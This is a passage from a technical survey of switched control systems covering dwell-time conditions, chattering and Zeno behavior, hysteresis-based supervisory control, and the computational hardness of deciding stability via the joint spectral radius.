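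Liu and colleagues combined the two limits into a running total. Each switch adds a fixed amount, each second in an unstable mode adds another, and every second that passes subtracts one. For the rates in the table, the amounts added must be slightly more than 1.15 per switch and 1.5 per second in an unstable mode. If the total over any interval never exceeds a fixed limit, the state converges. A decision module could track this total while the machine runs and block switches to the task policy when it is too high. To cover every interval, the module would have to reset the total to zero whenever it became negative, so that a long quiet period didn't offset a long turn by the policy later.

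A system can spend most of its time in unstable modes and still converge. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (San Martín and O'Farrell, 2009) gives a discrete-time example with one stable mode and two unstable ones. In one step, the stable mode multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most 0.623, and the unstable modes by at most 1.301 and 1.201. The product of these factors is 0.973. With modes chosen at random, the system spent about two thirds of its steps in unstable modes, and the state still went to zero. The condition on ρ would allow unstable modes in only 64 percent of steps if it used the larger growth rate for both, so the example also shows why it helps to use each mode's own rate.

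Random switching satisfies the condition only in the long run. Ten unstable steps in a row could multiply the distance by as much as 14, and longer runs will eventually occur. Conditions on long-run frequencies make the state converge, but they do not give constants M and β that hold for every signal. A machine that must stay within limits needs a condition that holds over every interval.

Applying these results to a neural policy requires a value for λu. The policy needs no Lyapunov function of its own, so the fallback's function V can serve both modes. Then μ = 1, and only the share of time spent in each mode matters. But V' ≤ λuV must hold at every state the machine can reach. Since V is zero at the equilibrium, this condition requires a machine that starts there to stay there. If the policy applies even a slight force at the equilibrium, the machine moves away, and no value of λu satisfies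 the condition.

The guaranteed share can also be tiny. Suppose the soft controller is the cart's fallback, with V = q² + qv + v², and the stiff one is the unverified policy. Under the stiff controller, V can rise at a relative rate of up to 25.2 per second, so the condition allows the policy to run less than 4 percent of the time. The stiff controller is stable and could run forever, but the calculation assumes V always rises at its maximum rate, although under this controller it soon falls again.

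### Which controller should wait

A minimum time between switches can keep a bad controller active. Suppose a faulty policy starts pushing the one-kilogram cart away from the mark with a constant force of 5 newtons. The cart reaches the end stop, one meter away, after 0.63 seconds. If every controller had to stay active for at least 1.74 seconds, the fallback could not take over in time.

Hespanha and Morse warn that with nonlinear plants, forced waiting can lead to *finite escape*, in which the state reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if the plant obeys x' = x² + u and the active controller sets u to zero, the state escapes after 1/x(0) seconds, which is a tenth of a second from x(0) = 10. Some starting states escape before the required wait ends, however short it is. In *Nonlinear Switched Systems with State Dependent Dwell-Time* (2002), De Persis, De Santis and Morse studied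 waits whose length depends on the state.

The stability argument still works if only the fallback has to wait before switching. Suppose first that the policy's mode is stable. Over one cycle, the two switches raise the active function by at most a factor of μ², and staying in the fallback for a time t lowers it by a factor of e^(λt). Any time in the policy's mode lowers it further. The fallback therefore has to stay active for longer than 2 ln(μ)/λ, but the system can switch away from the policy at any moment. With Branicky's modes, this minimum is 2.30 seconds, twice the limit when both controllers wait.

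If the policy may be destabilizing, the fallback has to undo the growth from the policy's turn as well. After the policy has run for a time tp, the fallback must stay for longer than

(2 ln(μ) + λu tp)/λs.

With the rates in the table, a three-second turn by the policy requires a wait of 3.8 seconds.

A safety architecture should therefore keep the fallback in control for the full wait, but let the decision module end the policy's turn at once. This slows the task, because the fallback may stay in charge after the danger has passed. It does not make the machine less safe, provided the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from the state in which it takes over.

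That condition also limits how long each of the policy's turns can last, because the fallback cannot undo a collision, however long it runs afterward. A clock can cap the length of each turn, but a cap that is safe from every starting state may be too short for the policy to do anything useful. A module that measures the state can let the policy continue for as long as the fallback could still recover.

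## 1992 to 2003: switching rules, chattering and Zeno behavior

A module that measures the state needs a rule for choosing the next mode, and the rule then generates the switching signal as the machine moves. Hespanha, in a review of Liberzon's book *Switching in Systems and Control*, describes such a system with a pair of equations,

x' = f_σ(x) and σ = φ(x, σ⁻),

where σ⁻ is the mode that was active a moment earlier. If φ ignores σ⁻, the rule has no memory and simply assigns a mode to each region of the state space.

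Switching rules without memory can require more switches than any machine can carry out. The switching signal then violates the limits on switching frequency and the assumption, common to most stability theorems, that it switches finitely many times in any bounded time interval.

### Chattering and sliding

Branicky's two modes both turn the state clockwise, so the state crosses any line through the equilibrium and moves on. The motion is different if each mode pushes the state into the region of the other. Take again the modes

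A₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1] and A₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1],

which are both stable, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ start out positive, in which case they stay positive. Mode 1 raises x₁ relative to x₂, and mode 2 does the opposite. An engineer who wants to keep the two variables equal might use mode 1 whenever x₁ is smaller and mode 2 whenever x₂ is smaller.

When x₁ and x₂ both equal z, the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at the rate 4z in mode 1 and −4z in mode 2. As soon as mode 1 carries the state across the line x₁ = x₂, mode 2 takes over and pushes it back. This causes *chattering*, very rapid switching back and forth at a boundary.

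With an ideal switch, the state would slide along the line, a motion that satisfies neither mode's equation. The course notes *Switched systems* suggest simulating such a rule with a finite time step, which produces a zigzag along the line, and then shrinking the step until the zigzag becomes a smooth slide.

A. F. Filippov's method calculates it as the weighted average of the two velocities that keeps the state on the boundary. If the vector g is at right angles to the boundary and the modes have the velocities f₁ and f₂ there, the formula in *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) is

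f = (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂, with α = g'f₁/(g'f₁ − g'f₂).

In the example, g'f₁ is 4z and g'f₂ is −4z, so α is 1/2. The velocities (3z, −z) and (−z, 3z) average to (z, z), so the state grows like e^t. The rule keeps the variables equal but drives both to infinity, although each controller alone would bring them to zero. Alternating quickly between these modes on a timetable has the same effect, but here the switching times result from the rule.

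Filippov's definition also covers points where several regions meet. According to *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009), the allowed velocities at such a point are all the weighted averages of the neighboring regions' velocities, which form a convex polyhedron. Solutions exist under mild conditions, but *Timescale Limits of Linear-Threshold Networks* (2026) notes that they are generally not unique. For example, if the two modes above swap regions, each pushes the state away from the line. A state that starts on the line can then stay there for any length of time and leave on either side.

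Filippov's method is also only a convention. The modes' equations don't define a velocity on the boundary, so someone has to choose one. Suda (2019), in *A characterization of Filippov vector fields*, shows that Filippov's choice follows from reasonable geometric and dynamical requirements. Still, another choice can be more accurate, depending on how the machine responds to switching. Suppose a fan's thrust equals the square of its speed, and a rule chatters between speeds 0 and 2, spending equal time at each. If the fan keeps up with the switching, the average thrust is 2, as Filippov's method predicts. If the fan responds too slowly to keep up, it settles near speed 1, where the thrust is only about 1.

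Some engineers produce sliding on purpose because it holds the state close to a chosen boundary despite disturbances. *Higher Order Sliding Modes* (2002) describes chattering as the main drawback, since it makes the machine vibrate dangerously at high frequency. The state's largest deviation from the boundary is proportional to the time between measurements. In the example, with z = 1 and a measurement every millisecond, x₁ and x₂ differ by up to about 0.004. Measuring ten times as often reduces the deviation to a tenth, but requires the machine to switch ten times as often.

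### A robot at the edge of an obstacle

In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata* (1999), Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues studied chattering in a mobile robot. One controller steers the robot toward a goal. When the robot comes within a fixed distance of an obstacle, another controller takes over and steers directly away from it. If the obstacle is in the way, the first controller drives the robot back within that distance each time the second drives it out, so control keeps switching between them.

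Filippov's average of the two velocities points along the circle. If both controllers drive the robot at speed V, and the directions to the goal and to the obstacle differ by an angle θ, the robot slides at V tan(θ/2), which is 58 percent of V at 60 degrees. If the goal is directly behind the obstacle, the sliding speed is zero, so the robot stops in front of the obstacle, although neither controller stops it by itself.

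Egerstedt and colleagues simulated three designs. Switching between the two controllers made the robot chatter around the obstacle, while blending their commands gave a smooth path. Adding a third mode that steers along the circle also gave a smooth path, even though only one mode is active at a time. They report that the same code also ran satisfactorily on a real robot, a Nomad 200, but show only the simulated runs. Safety filters, which override a controller at the edge of a safe set, can chatter for the same reason.

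### Infinitely many switches in a finite time

A rule can also cause switches at shorter and shorter intervals, so that infinitely many occur in a finite time. This is called *Zeno behavior*, after Zeno of Elea, whose paradoxes include Achilles and the tortoise.

A standard example has two water tanks. In *Hybrid Automata*, Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (2000) credit it to R. Alur and T. A. Henzinger. Suppose each tank loses 2 liters a minute, and a single pipe delivers 3 liters a minute to one tank at a time. The aim is to keep each tank above a threshold, so the pipe switches to the tank without inflow whenever that tank falls to its threshold. At the start, each tank holds 1 liter more than its threshold and the pipe is filling tank 1.

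Tank 1 gains 1 liter a minute while tank 2 loses 2, so the first switch comes after half a minute. Tank 1 then has an excess of 1.5 liters, which drains in 0.75 minutes. Each later interval is half as long as the one before.

| Switch | Time (min) | Excess in tank 1 (liters) | Excess in tank 2 (liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8125 | 0 | 0.1875 |
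| 10 | 1.9971 | 0 | 0.0029 |

The intervals add up to 0.5 + 0.75(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 minutes, so infinitely many switches occur before t = 2. The total excess also reaches zero at t = 2, because it starts at 2 liters and falls by 1 liter a minute, with 4 liters flowing out and 3 flowing in. Infinitely many switches occur in a finite time whenever the inflow is larger than either outflow but smaller than their sum.

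The model does not define the water levels beyond t = 2, because infinitely many switches occur before then. Until that time, neither tank falls below its threshold. One could therefore prove that the levels in the model never fall too low, but the real tanks would still drain, because more water leaves than arrives.

*Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System up to and Beyond a Zeno Point* explains that simulators of such models have had to either ignore some events or risk looping forever.

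### What happens after the Zeno time

A digital controller can switch only when it takes a measurement. Suppose it measures the tanks once a second. Soon after t = 2 both tanks are below their thresholds, so the pipe switches tanks at every measurement. Each tank then receives 1.5 liters a minute on average and loses 2. If the thresholds are 1 liter above empty, both tanks run dry at about t = 4.

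Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the dynamics of the switch, which the model treats as instantaneous. For example, if the pipe takes half a second to swing and delivers no water while moving, half the inflow is lost and the tanks run dry at about t = 2.8.

To continue a model past the Zeno time, engineers *regularize* it. They give the ideal switch a small imperfection, such as a delay, calculate the motion, and let the imperfection shrink to zero. Johansson (1999), in *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata*, warns that different regularizations can lead to different continuations.

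In the tank example, the switching rule could require the pipe to refill a tank to its threshold before moving to the other. This changes nothing before t = 2, because the tank with inflow is always above its threshold when the other one needs water. After t = 2, each refill takes twice as long as the one before, while the other tank drains. If a tiny delay starts this process, the first tank runs dry between t = 3 and t = 3.5, at a time that depends on the delay, however small it is.

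A bouncing ball is easier to regularize. In *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, Johansson considers a ball that leaves the ground at 10 meters per second and keeps half its speed at each bounce. If gravity is 10 meters per second squared, the flights last 2 seconds, 1 second, half a second and so on, so infinitely many bounces occur within 4 seconds, the Zeno time. Egerstedt and colleagues replace the hard ground with a very stiff spring, and the ball then stays on the ground after the Zeno time.

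Even an optimal switching rule can produce Zeno behavior. Suppose the motor of the one-kilogram cart can push with at most 1 newton, and the aim is to minimize the integral of q² over time. The best controller pushes with full force in alternating directions, at shorter and shorter intervals, and switches infinitely often in a finite time. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry note in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems* that specialists in optimal control call this Fuller's phenomenon.

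### Why hysteresis limits the switching

Johansson's lecture proves that the state of a switched system converges to a single point as the system approaches its Zeno time. It also shows that, under mild conditions, this point lies on the switching boundary of every mode that keeps recurring. In the tank example, it is the state in which both tanks are at their thresholds. If the boundaries have no point in common, this kind of Zeno behavior is impossible.

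*Hysteresis* separates the boundaries. Suppose the rule switches from mode 1 to mode 2 when a measured quantity y rises to b, and back when y falls to a lower value a. Let δ = b − a be the gap between the thresholds. Just after a switch to mode 2, y equals b, and the next switch can't come until y has fallen to a. Since y is continuous and changes at a speed of at most s, this takes at least

δ/s

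seconds. The same argument applies in the other direction, so δ/s is a dwell time. If the measurement can be wrong by up to r in either direction, the true quantity might travel only δ − 2r between switches, so the gap has to be wider than 2r.

A gap between switching thresholds can guarantee a minimum time between switches even when the exact thresholds are unknown. *Modeling of Hybrid Systems* describes a thermostat that turns the heating on somewhere between 16 and 18 degrees and off somewhere between 20 and 22. The two thresholds are at least 2 degrees apart, so if the room's temperature never changes by more than 6 degrees an hour, at least 20 minutes pass between switches.

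Hysteresis prevents chattering but does not ensure stability. In the sliding example, suppose mode 1 runs until x₁ is twice x₂, and mode 2 then runs until x₂ is twice x₁. The modes switch every 0.375 seconds, and the state grows by 37 percent between switches. A wider gap makes each mode run longer, but the state shrinks only if each mode runs until its variable is more than about 8.8 times the other, which takes about 2.2 seconds. An engineer therefore has to choose a gap wide enough to enforce a minimum dwell time as well as to prevent chattering.

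A wider gap also keeps a mode active for longer after the state has left the region intended for that mode. If a safety module uses thresholds on a Lyapunov function, they have to be early enough to allow for this delay.

### Supervisory control

Hysteresis is also useful when the rule compares candidate controllers instead of watching a single quantity. In *supervisory control*, the plant has unknown parameters, and no single controller works for all their possible values. The cart, for example, might carry a load that brings its mass to 1, 2 or 4 kilograms. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, describe a supervisor with the following parts:

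- An *estimator* for each possible parameter value p predicts the plant's output. Its prediction error is e_p.
- A *monitoring signal* μ_p gives each p a score, which adds up the squares of past errors and gradually forgets old ones. A low score means that the parameter value fits the measurements well.
- A *switching logic* compares the scores and activates the controller for the parameter value that fits best.

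The supervisor may select the wrong controller for the real plant. But the output still settles if the active controller's model predicts it well, because the output then behaves almost as the model would under that controller. If the output does not settle, the prediction error must be large, so the score rises and the supervisor switches to another controller.

If the supervisor always chose the controller with the lowest score, two nearly equal scores could cross repeatedly and cause chattering. In 1988, R. H. Middleton and colleagues published a hysteresis rule that keeps the active controller until its score exceeds the lowest score by a fixed amount h. *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (Morse, Mayne and Goodwin, 1992) applied the rule to a broader range of adaptive controllers.

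With finitely many candidates and no noise, the switching eventually stops. Suppose that the scores never fall and that the score of the true parameter value never exceeds some number B. A candidate has the lowest score when the supervisor selects it, so its score is then at most B. Its score rises by at least h before the supervisor drops it, so the supervisor can select it at most 1 + B/h times. The last controller may not be the one for the true parameter value, but its score stays below B + h.

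### From hysteresis to an average dwell time

This argument fails under constant noise. Without forgetting, even the true parameter value's score grows without bound, so B does not exist. Forgetting allows the scores to fall.

Hespanha's doctoral thesis of 1998 introduced a *scale-independent* rule, which switches when the active score reaches 1 + h times the lowest score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, and the number can even vary over time. Suppose the score is

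μ_p(t) = ε + (starting value) e^(−2λt) + ∫ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) e_p(τ)² dτ,

where the integral covers the time since the start, λ sets the speed of forgetting and ε is a small positive constant. Multiplying every score by e^(2λt) cancels the forgetting, so these scaled scores never fall. The earlier argument then works with factors in place of sums, because a candidate's scaled score must grow by a factor of at least 1 + h before the supervisor can return to it.

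Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse used this to count the switches. If the noise is bounded, the scaled score of the true parameter value is at most Ce^(2λt) for some constant C. No scaled score is ever below εe^(2λt). The ratio between these limits determines how many factors of 1 + h can fit into an interval. With m candidates, the number of switches in any interval of length T is at most N0 + T/τa, with

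τa = ln(1 + h)/(2λm) and N0 = 1 + m + m ln(C/ε)/ln(1 + h).

This is an average dwell time. If τa is long enough to satisfy the average dwell-time theorem, the noise cannot make the loop diverge, even if the switching never stops.

With five candidates, h = 1 and λ = 0.01 per second, the average dwell time is 6.9 seconds. Raising h or lowering λ lengthens it, but the supervisor then tolerates a worse fit or takes longer to detect a change in the plant. The engineer can choose these settings without knowing how strong the noise is. However, if C is 1,000 times ε, N0 is about 56, so the guarantee allows bursts of dozens of switches, and the state could travel far before it settles.

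The rule does not provide a fixed dwell time. The argument for δ/s requires a known limit on how fast the scores change, but a score can rise as fast as the square of the prediction error, whose size is not known in advance.

The constant ε prevents the supervisor from chattering when all the errors are close to zero. But because of ε, the analysis guarantees only that the output ends up close to zero once the noise has died out. A smaller ε brings the output closer to zero but also raises N0.

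The main contribution of the 2003 paper is to extend the method to parameters that can take any value in a continuous range. The engineer divides the range into m small sets and designs one controller for each. The supervisor compares the best score from each set, and the same limit on switching applies.

The guarantee is weaker if none of the models matches the plant exactly. Hespanha and colleagues prove that all signals stay bounded for any given range of starting states, provided the mismatch is small enough. A larger range may require a smaller mismatch. If no model is close to the plant, the supervisor still picks the one with the lowest score, but nothing ensures that this model's controller works.

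### When the plant cannot wait

Hespanha and colleagues avoided a fixed dwell time partly because of finite escape, the danger that a nonlinear plant reaches infinity during the wait.

Suppose the plant is x' = px² + u, where p is either 1 or −1. The controller for each value cancels the first term and adds damping, u = −px² − x. If p is 1 but the supervisor starts with the controller for −1, the closed loop is x' = 2x² − x. From x = 10, the state escapes to infinity after 0.051 seconds, before a supervisor with a dwell time of 0.1 seconds can switch to the correct controller.

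Hysteresis lets the supervisor react sooner because the wrong model's prediction error grows with the state. In one example, the estimators follow z' = −(z − x) + px² + u, where z is the predicted state, and both start with the correct state and a score of 0.01. With h = 1, the supervisor switches when the wrong model's score reaches 0.02. This happens after about 0.008 seconds, when x is about 12, and the correct controller then brings the state to zero. From a larger starting state, the plant escapes sooner, but the wrong model's score also goes to infinity, so the supervisor still switches in time.

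This assumes that the supervisor measures continuously. A digital supervisor cannot react between measurements, so the time between them acts as a short dwell time. If it measures every millisecond and x starts above about 500, the plant escapes before the first measurement.

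## 1997 to 2025: why stability under switching is hard to decide

Limits on switching protect a machine only if someone can enforce them. When the switching signal is unknown, the machine has to be stable under arbitrary switching, and an engineer who fails to find a common Lyapunov function still doesn't know whether it is. In discrete time, a single number, the joint spectral radius, determines whether the machine is stable. Computing it can take an enormous amount of work, and theorems published since 1997 show that no general method avoids this.

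### The joint spectral radius

Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced the *joint spectral radius* in 1960. Take all products of k matrices from a given set, in any order and with repetition. Find the product with the largest norm, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The k-th root of this norm is the worst growth per step over k steps, and the joint spectral radius ρ is its limit for long products:

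ρ = lim max ‖A_σ(k) … A_σ(1)‖^(1/k) as k → ∞.

A different measure of vector size changes the individual terms but not the limit. For a single matrix, ρ is the ordinary *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

A switched linear system in discrete time is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ < 1. If ρ < 1, there are a k and a c < 1 such that every product of k modes has norm at most c. The state therefore shrinks by at least the factor c every k steps under every switching signal. Conversely, if the system is uniformly exponentially stable, the norm of every product of k modes is below Me^(−βk). The k-th root of this bound tends to e^(−β) as k grows, so ρ ≤ e^(−β) < 1.

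For every k, the products of length k give two bounds:

(largest spectral radius)^(1/k) ≤ ρ ≤ (largest norm)^(1/k).

The lower bound holds because a periodic signal can repeat the same product forever. The upper bound holds because any long product splits into blocks of length k, and no block stretches a vector by more than the largest norm. In 1992 M. Berger and Y. Wang proved that, for a finite set of matrices, the lower bounds also come arbitrarily close to ρ as k grows.

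The gains K₁ = [0 3; 0 0] and K₂ = [0 0; 3 0] from the two-step example illustrate the bounds. Each matrix has spectral radius 0 and norm 3, so the bounds for k = 1 place ρ only between 0 and 3. For k = 2, the product K₁K₂ = [9 0; 0 0] has spectral radius 9, which raises the lower bound to √9 = 3. So ρ is exactly 3, and no signal makes the state grow faster in the long run than alternating between the two gains.

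### How quickly the work grows

Two modes give 2^k products of length k, about a million for k = 20 and over 10^15 for k = 50. Six modes already give 60 million products of length 10.

How large k must be depends on the norm. Take the modes

c[1 1; 0 1] and c[1 0; 1 1],

each of which is stable by itself if c is below 1. Their product has spectral radius 2.618c², so alternating between them multiplies the state by about 1.618c per step. The pair is therefore unstable if c is above 0.618. Now let c be 0.61, and measure each product by its largest row sum, which is a valid norm. The upper bound first falls below 1 at k = 13, after 8,192 products. For c = 0.618, which is just below the exact limit, k has to be nearly 2,900, and the number of products has more than 860 digits.

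With ordinary length as the measure, k = 1 is enough in both cases, because neither mode can stretch a vector by more than 1.618c and so the upper bound equals the lower bound. A norm that shrinks in every mode is a common Lyapunov function. The converse theorem implies that such a norm exists whenever ρ < 1, but finding it is difficult.

### Hard to approximate

Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) proved in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices* that no algorithm can efficiently approximate ρ for all pairs of matrices, unless P = NP. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows at most like a power of the size of the matrices and of the number of digits requested. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

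The proof starts from *satisfiability*, the standard hard problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that m given clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₃", all hold. Tsitsiklis and Blondel built two matrices of zeros and ones that move tokens through a network. A token at the start node splits into m tokens, one for each clause. The next n factors of the product set the variables one by one, with one matrix standing for "true" and the other for "false". A token returns to the start if its clause holds and disappears otherwise.

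Each cycle takes n + 2 steps. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, repeating it multiplies the number of tokens by m per cycle, so ρ is at least m^(1/(n+2)). If none does, ρ is at most (m − 1)^(1/(n+2)). Computing ρ accurately enough would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

The required accuracy is high. With 30 variables and 100 clauses, the two values are 1.1548 and 1.1544, a difference of 0.03 percent. Tsitsiklis and Blondel thought the problem might also be hard for some fixed accuracy, but did not prove it.

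Deciding whether ρ < 1 is hard in the same sense. The 1997 paper claimed this even for matrices of zeros and ones, but *Lyapunov Exponents of Pairs of Matrices, a Correction* withdrew that part after L. Gurvits found a fast algorithm for this case. The case is easy because the products contain only whole numbers, so they can converge to zero only by becoming zero. For n × n matrices A₀ and A₁ of this kind, one can check whether (A₀ + A₁)^n is zero, since this power is the sum of all products of length n.

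### An undecidable question

A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly for every input in finite time. In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (2000), Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that two questions about pairs of matrices with rational entries are undecidable: whether ρ ≤ 1, and whether all products of the two matrices stay bounded.

They used a *probabilistic automaton*, a device that moves at random among finitely many states as it reads a word. Each letter has a matrix of probabilities for the next move, so reading a word means multiplying the matrices of its letters. Some states count as accepting, and it is undecidable whether any word brings the automaton to one of them with probability above a given threshold, say 0.5.

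To turn this into a question about growth, Blondel and Tsitsiklis added a matrix that restarts the automaton. It discards the probability outside the accepting states, divides the rest by the threshold and puts the result on the starting state. If the threshold is 0.5 and some word is accepted with probability 0.6, reading that word and restarting multiplies the value on the starting state by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and repeating this makes the products grow without bound. If no word exceeds the threshold, reading a word and restarting never increases that value, and all products stay bounded. A program that could decide whether the products are bounded could therefore answer the question about the automaton.

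This construction uses one matrix per letter plus the restart matrix, but two matrices are enough. The first contains all the original matrices as blocks along its diagonal, and the second shifts the state from one block to the next. By choosing how many times to shift before using the first matrix, one can apply the original matrices in any order. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) proves the result even when both matrices have only positive entries.

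The theorem does not settle whether stability is decidable. The rows of a probability matrix each add up to 1, so the matrix has the eigenvalue 1, and every system built this way has ρ ≥ 1. For these systems, it is undecidable whether ρ = 1 or ρ > 1. According to *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015), it was still unknown then whether a program could always decide if ρ < 1.

Knowing the switching rule doesn't necessarily make the question easier. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also considered systems that use one mode when a given combination of the state variables is at least zero and another when it is negative. In their example, the state includes two added variables, v and y, and the mode depends on the sign of y. For positive v, the ratio u = y/v changes to 2u − 1 if u is at least zero and to 2u + 1 if it is negative, so the mode at each step depends on the next binary digit of the starting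 ratio. Since the ratio can start anywhere between −1 and 1, any switching signal can be produced by choosing the right starting state. Whether all motions of such a system stay bounded is therefore undecidable too.

Designing a stabilizing signal is harder still, because it depends on the slowest growth that any order of the modes can produce. Tsitsiklis and Blondel proved that no algorithm can approximate this number for all pairs of matrices, even with unlimited running time and a large allowed error. Their proof uses the fact that no algorithm can always decide whether two given 48 × 48 integer matrices can be multiplied in some order, with repeats allowed, to give the zero matrix.

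### What these theorems mean for a given machine

The theorems rule out a method that works for all matrices, but they do not show that any particular system is hard. Two multiplications were enough to find ρ for K₁ and K₂. *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* notes that if the matrices are symmetric, or generate a solvable Lie algebra, ρ is the largest of their individual spectral radii. *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products* gives a test for whether products stay bounded when the entries are nonnegative whole numbers and ρ = 1.

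Engineers can also work around undecidability in practice. If ρ is not exactly 1, computing the two bounds will eventually show whether it is above or below 1. The computation might run forever only when ρ = 1, and a machine with ρ = 1 has no margin for errors in its model. An engineer can therefore compute the bounds until they are close together and reject the design if the upper bound is still not below 1. The remaining difficulty is computing time, which can be prohibitive for systems with many modes or state variables.

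### Is it enough to test periodic signals?

The lower bounds come from periodic signals, which raises the question of whether some periodic signal is always the worst. In 1995 J. C. Lagarias and Y. Wang discussed the *finiteness conjecture*, which states that for every finite set of matrices, some product of finite length k has a spectral radius of exactly ρ^k. The conjecture would have made stability decidable. A program could compute both bounds for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ρ < 1, the upper bound would eventually fall below 1, and otherwise some product would have a spectral radius of at least 1.

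Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse disproved the conjecture in 2002 with advanced tools from the theory of dynamical systems. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, outlined a more elementary proof. They studied the pair

A₀ = [1 1; 0 1] and αA₁ = α[1 0; 1 1],

where α is between 0 and 1. Write a periodic signal as the string of digits that it repeats. At α = 1 the worst signal is 01, simple alternation. Lowering α makes the second matrix less effective, so the worst signal uses it less often.

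Between the values of α where 01 is the worst signal and those where 001 is, combinations of the two produce more growth than either. At α = 0.776, 01 and 001 produce almost the same growth, a factor of 1.425 per step, but their combination 01001 produces 1.429. At the value of α where 01 and 01001 produce equal growth, their combination 0101001 produces more than either.

Blondel and colleagues proved that each periodic signal is the worst one on a closed interval of values of α, which may be a single point or empty. The intervals for two signals never overlap unless the signals eventually repeat the same pattern. There are only countably many periodic signals, and countably many disjoint closed intervals cannot fill the range from 0 to 1 unless one of them covers it all, which none does. So for uncountably many values of α, no periodic signal is the worst. In 2011 Kevin Hare, Ian Morris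 and colleagues computed one such value, about 0.7493.

Dividing both matrices by ρ at such a value gives a pair whose joint spectral radius is exactly 1. Every periodic switching signal brings the state to zero, because every product of the scaled matrices has a spectral radius below 1. Yet the pair is not stable under arbitrary switching, because some nonperiodic signal keeps the state from converging to zero.

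### Two periods that never match

The same question arises in continuous time. Shorten and colleagues asked in their survey whether a switched linear system must be stable under arbitrary switching if all weighted averages of its modes are stable and every periodic switching signal brings the state to zero. In October 2025, Ian Morris showed that it need not be, giving a counterexample with four modes and four state variables in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*.

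With two state variables the answer is yes. In a borderline case, the worst signal makes the state circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Because the state changes continuously, it must return to the direction in which it started, and repeating the signal from there gives a periodic signal. A discrete-time state can jump over its starting direction, which is why the discrete-time example needed only two state variables.

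Morris starts with a planar pair of this borderline kind. In his explicit example, the modes are approximately

A₀ = [−1 −0.222; 1.706 −0.13] and A₁ = [−0.13 −1.706; 0.222 −1].

Each mode is a stable spiral like Branicky's, but here the stretching in a badly timed quarter turn exactly cancels the decay. If the system switches each time the state crosses an axis, which happens every 1.81 seconds, the state travels around a closed loop forever. No switching signal can make the state grow without bound. Every periodic signal except this one and its time shifts brings the state to zero exponentially.

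He then combines two copies of this pair and runs the second √2 times as fast as the first. If the first copy is in state (x₁, x₂) and the second in state (z₁, z₂), the combined system's state variables are x₁z₁, x₁z₂, x₂z₁ and x₂z₂. Each copy has two modes, so the combined system has four, all of them linear. The size of the combined state is the product of the sizes of the two copies' states.

To keep the combined state away from zero, a signal has to keep both copies on their loops. The first copy has to switch every 1.81 seconds and the second every 1.28 seconds. A periodic signal can do this only if its period is a whole multiple of both copies' periods, which is impossible because the ratio of those periods is √2, an irrational number. Under any periodic signal, at least one copy therefore decays exponentially while the other stays bounded, so their product goes to zero. But a signal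 that follows both switching schedules, and therefore never repeats, keeps the combined state away from zero forever.

Morris notes that he and J. Bochi have announced a proof that no such example exists with three or fewer state variables. He could not determine whether two or three modes would be enough.

These examples all lie exactly on the border of stability. Shorten and colleagues report that in both discrete and continuous time, periodic signals come arbitrarily close to the fastest possible growth. With slightly weaker damping in Morris's system, some periodic signal would make the state diverge, while slightly stronger damping would make the system stable under arbitrary switching. An engineer who tests periodic signals is more likely to be misled by stopping at too short a period than by a system exactly on the border. Near the border, the shortest period that causes divergence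 may be very long.

### Certificates that a computer can find

Failing to find a bad signal doesn't prove stability, so engineers also need good upper bounds on ρ. The simplest come from a common quadratic function. Fritz John proved that an ellipsoid can approximate the unit ball of any norm in n dimensions to within a factor of √n, so the best quadratic function gives an upper bound of at most √n times ρ.

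In two dimensions the bound can really be √2 times too large. Consider the modes

A₁ = c[1 0; 1 0] and A₂ = c[0 1; 0 −1].

Mode 1 takes the state (a, b) to c(a, a), and mode 2 takes it to c(b, −b). Each multiplies the larger of |a| and |b| by at most c, so the pair is stable under arbitrary switching for every c below 1. But suppose V = pa² + 2qab + rb² is a common Lyapunov function. V must decrease when mode 1 starts at (1, 0) and when mode 2 starts at (0, 1), so c²(p + 2q + r) < p and c²(p − 2q + r) < r. Adding these gives 2c² < 1, so a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists only if c is below about 0.707.

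One remedy, as in continuous time, is a polynomial of higher degree. Pablo Parrilo and Ali Jadbabaie used sums of squares to bound the joint spectral radius in this way in 2008. For the pair above, degree 4 is enough. The function

V = (a² − b²)² + ε(a² + b²)²

falls in both modes for every c below 1 if ε is small enough, because each mode takes the state to a line where the first term is zero.

The other remedy is to use several quadratic functions. A *path-complete* certificate arranges them in a graph. Each node a has a function V_a, and each arrow from a to b is labeled with a mode i and represents the condition that V_b(A_i x) ≤ V_a(x) for every x. The graph is path-complete if every possible sequence of modes matches the labels along some path. The value of the current node's function then never rises along that path, whatever the switching signal.

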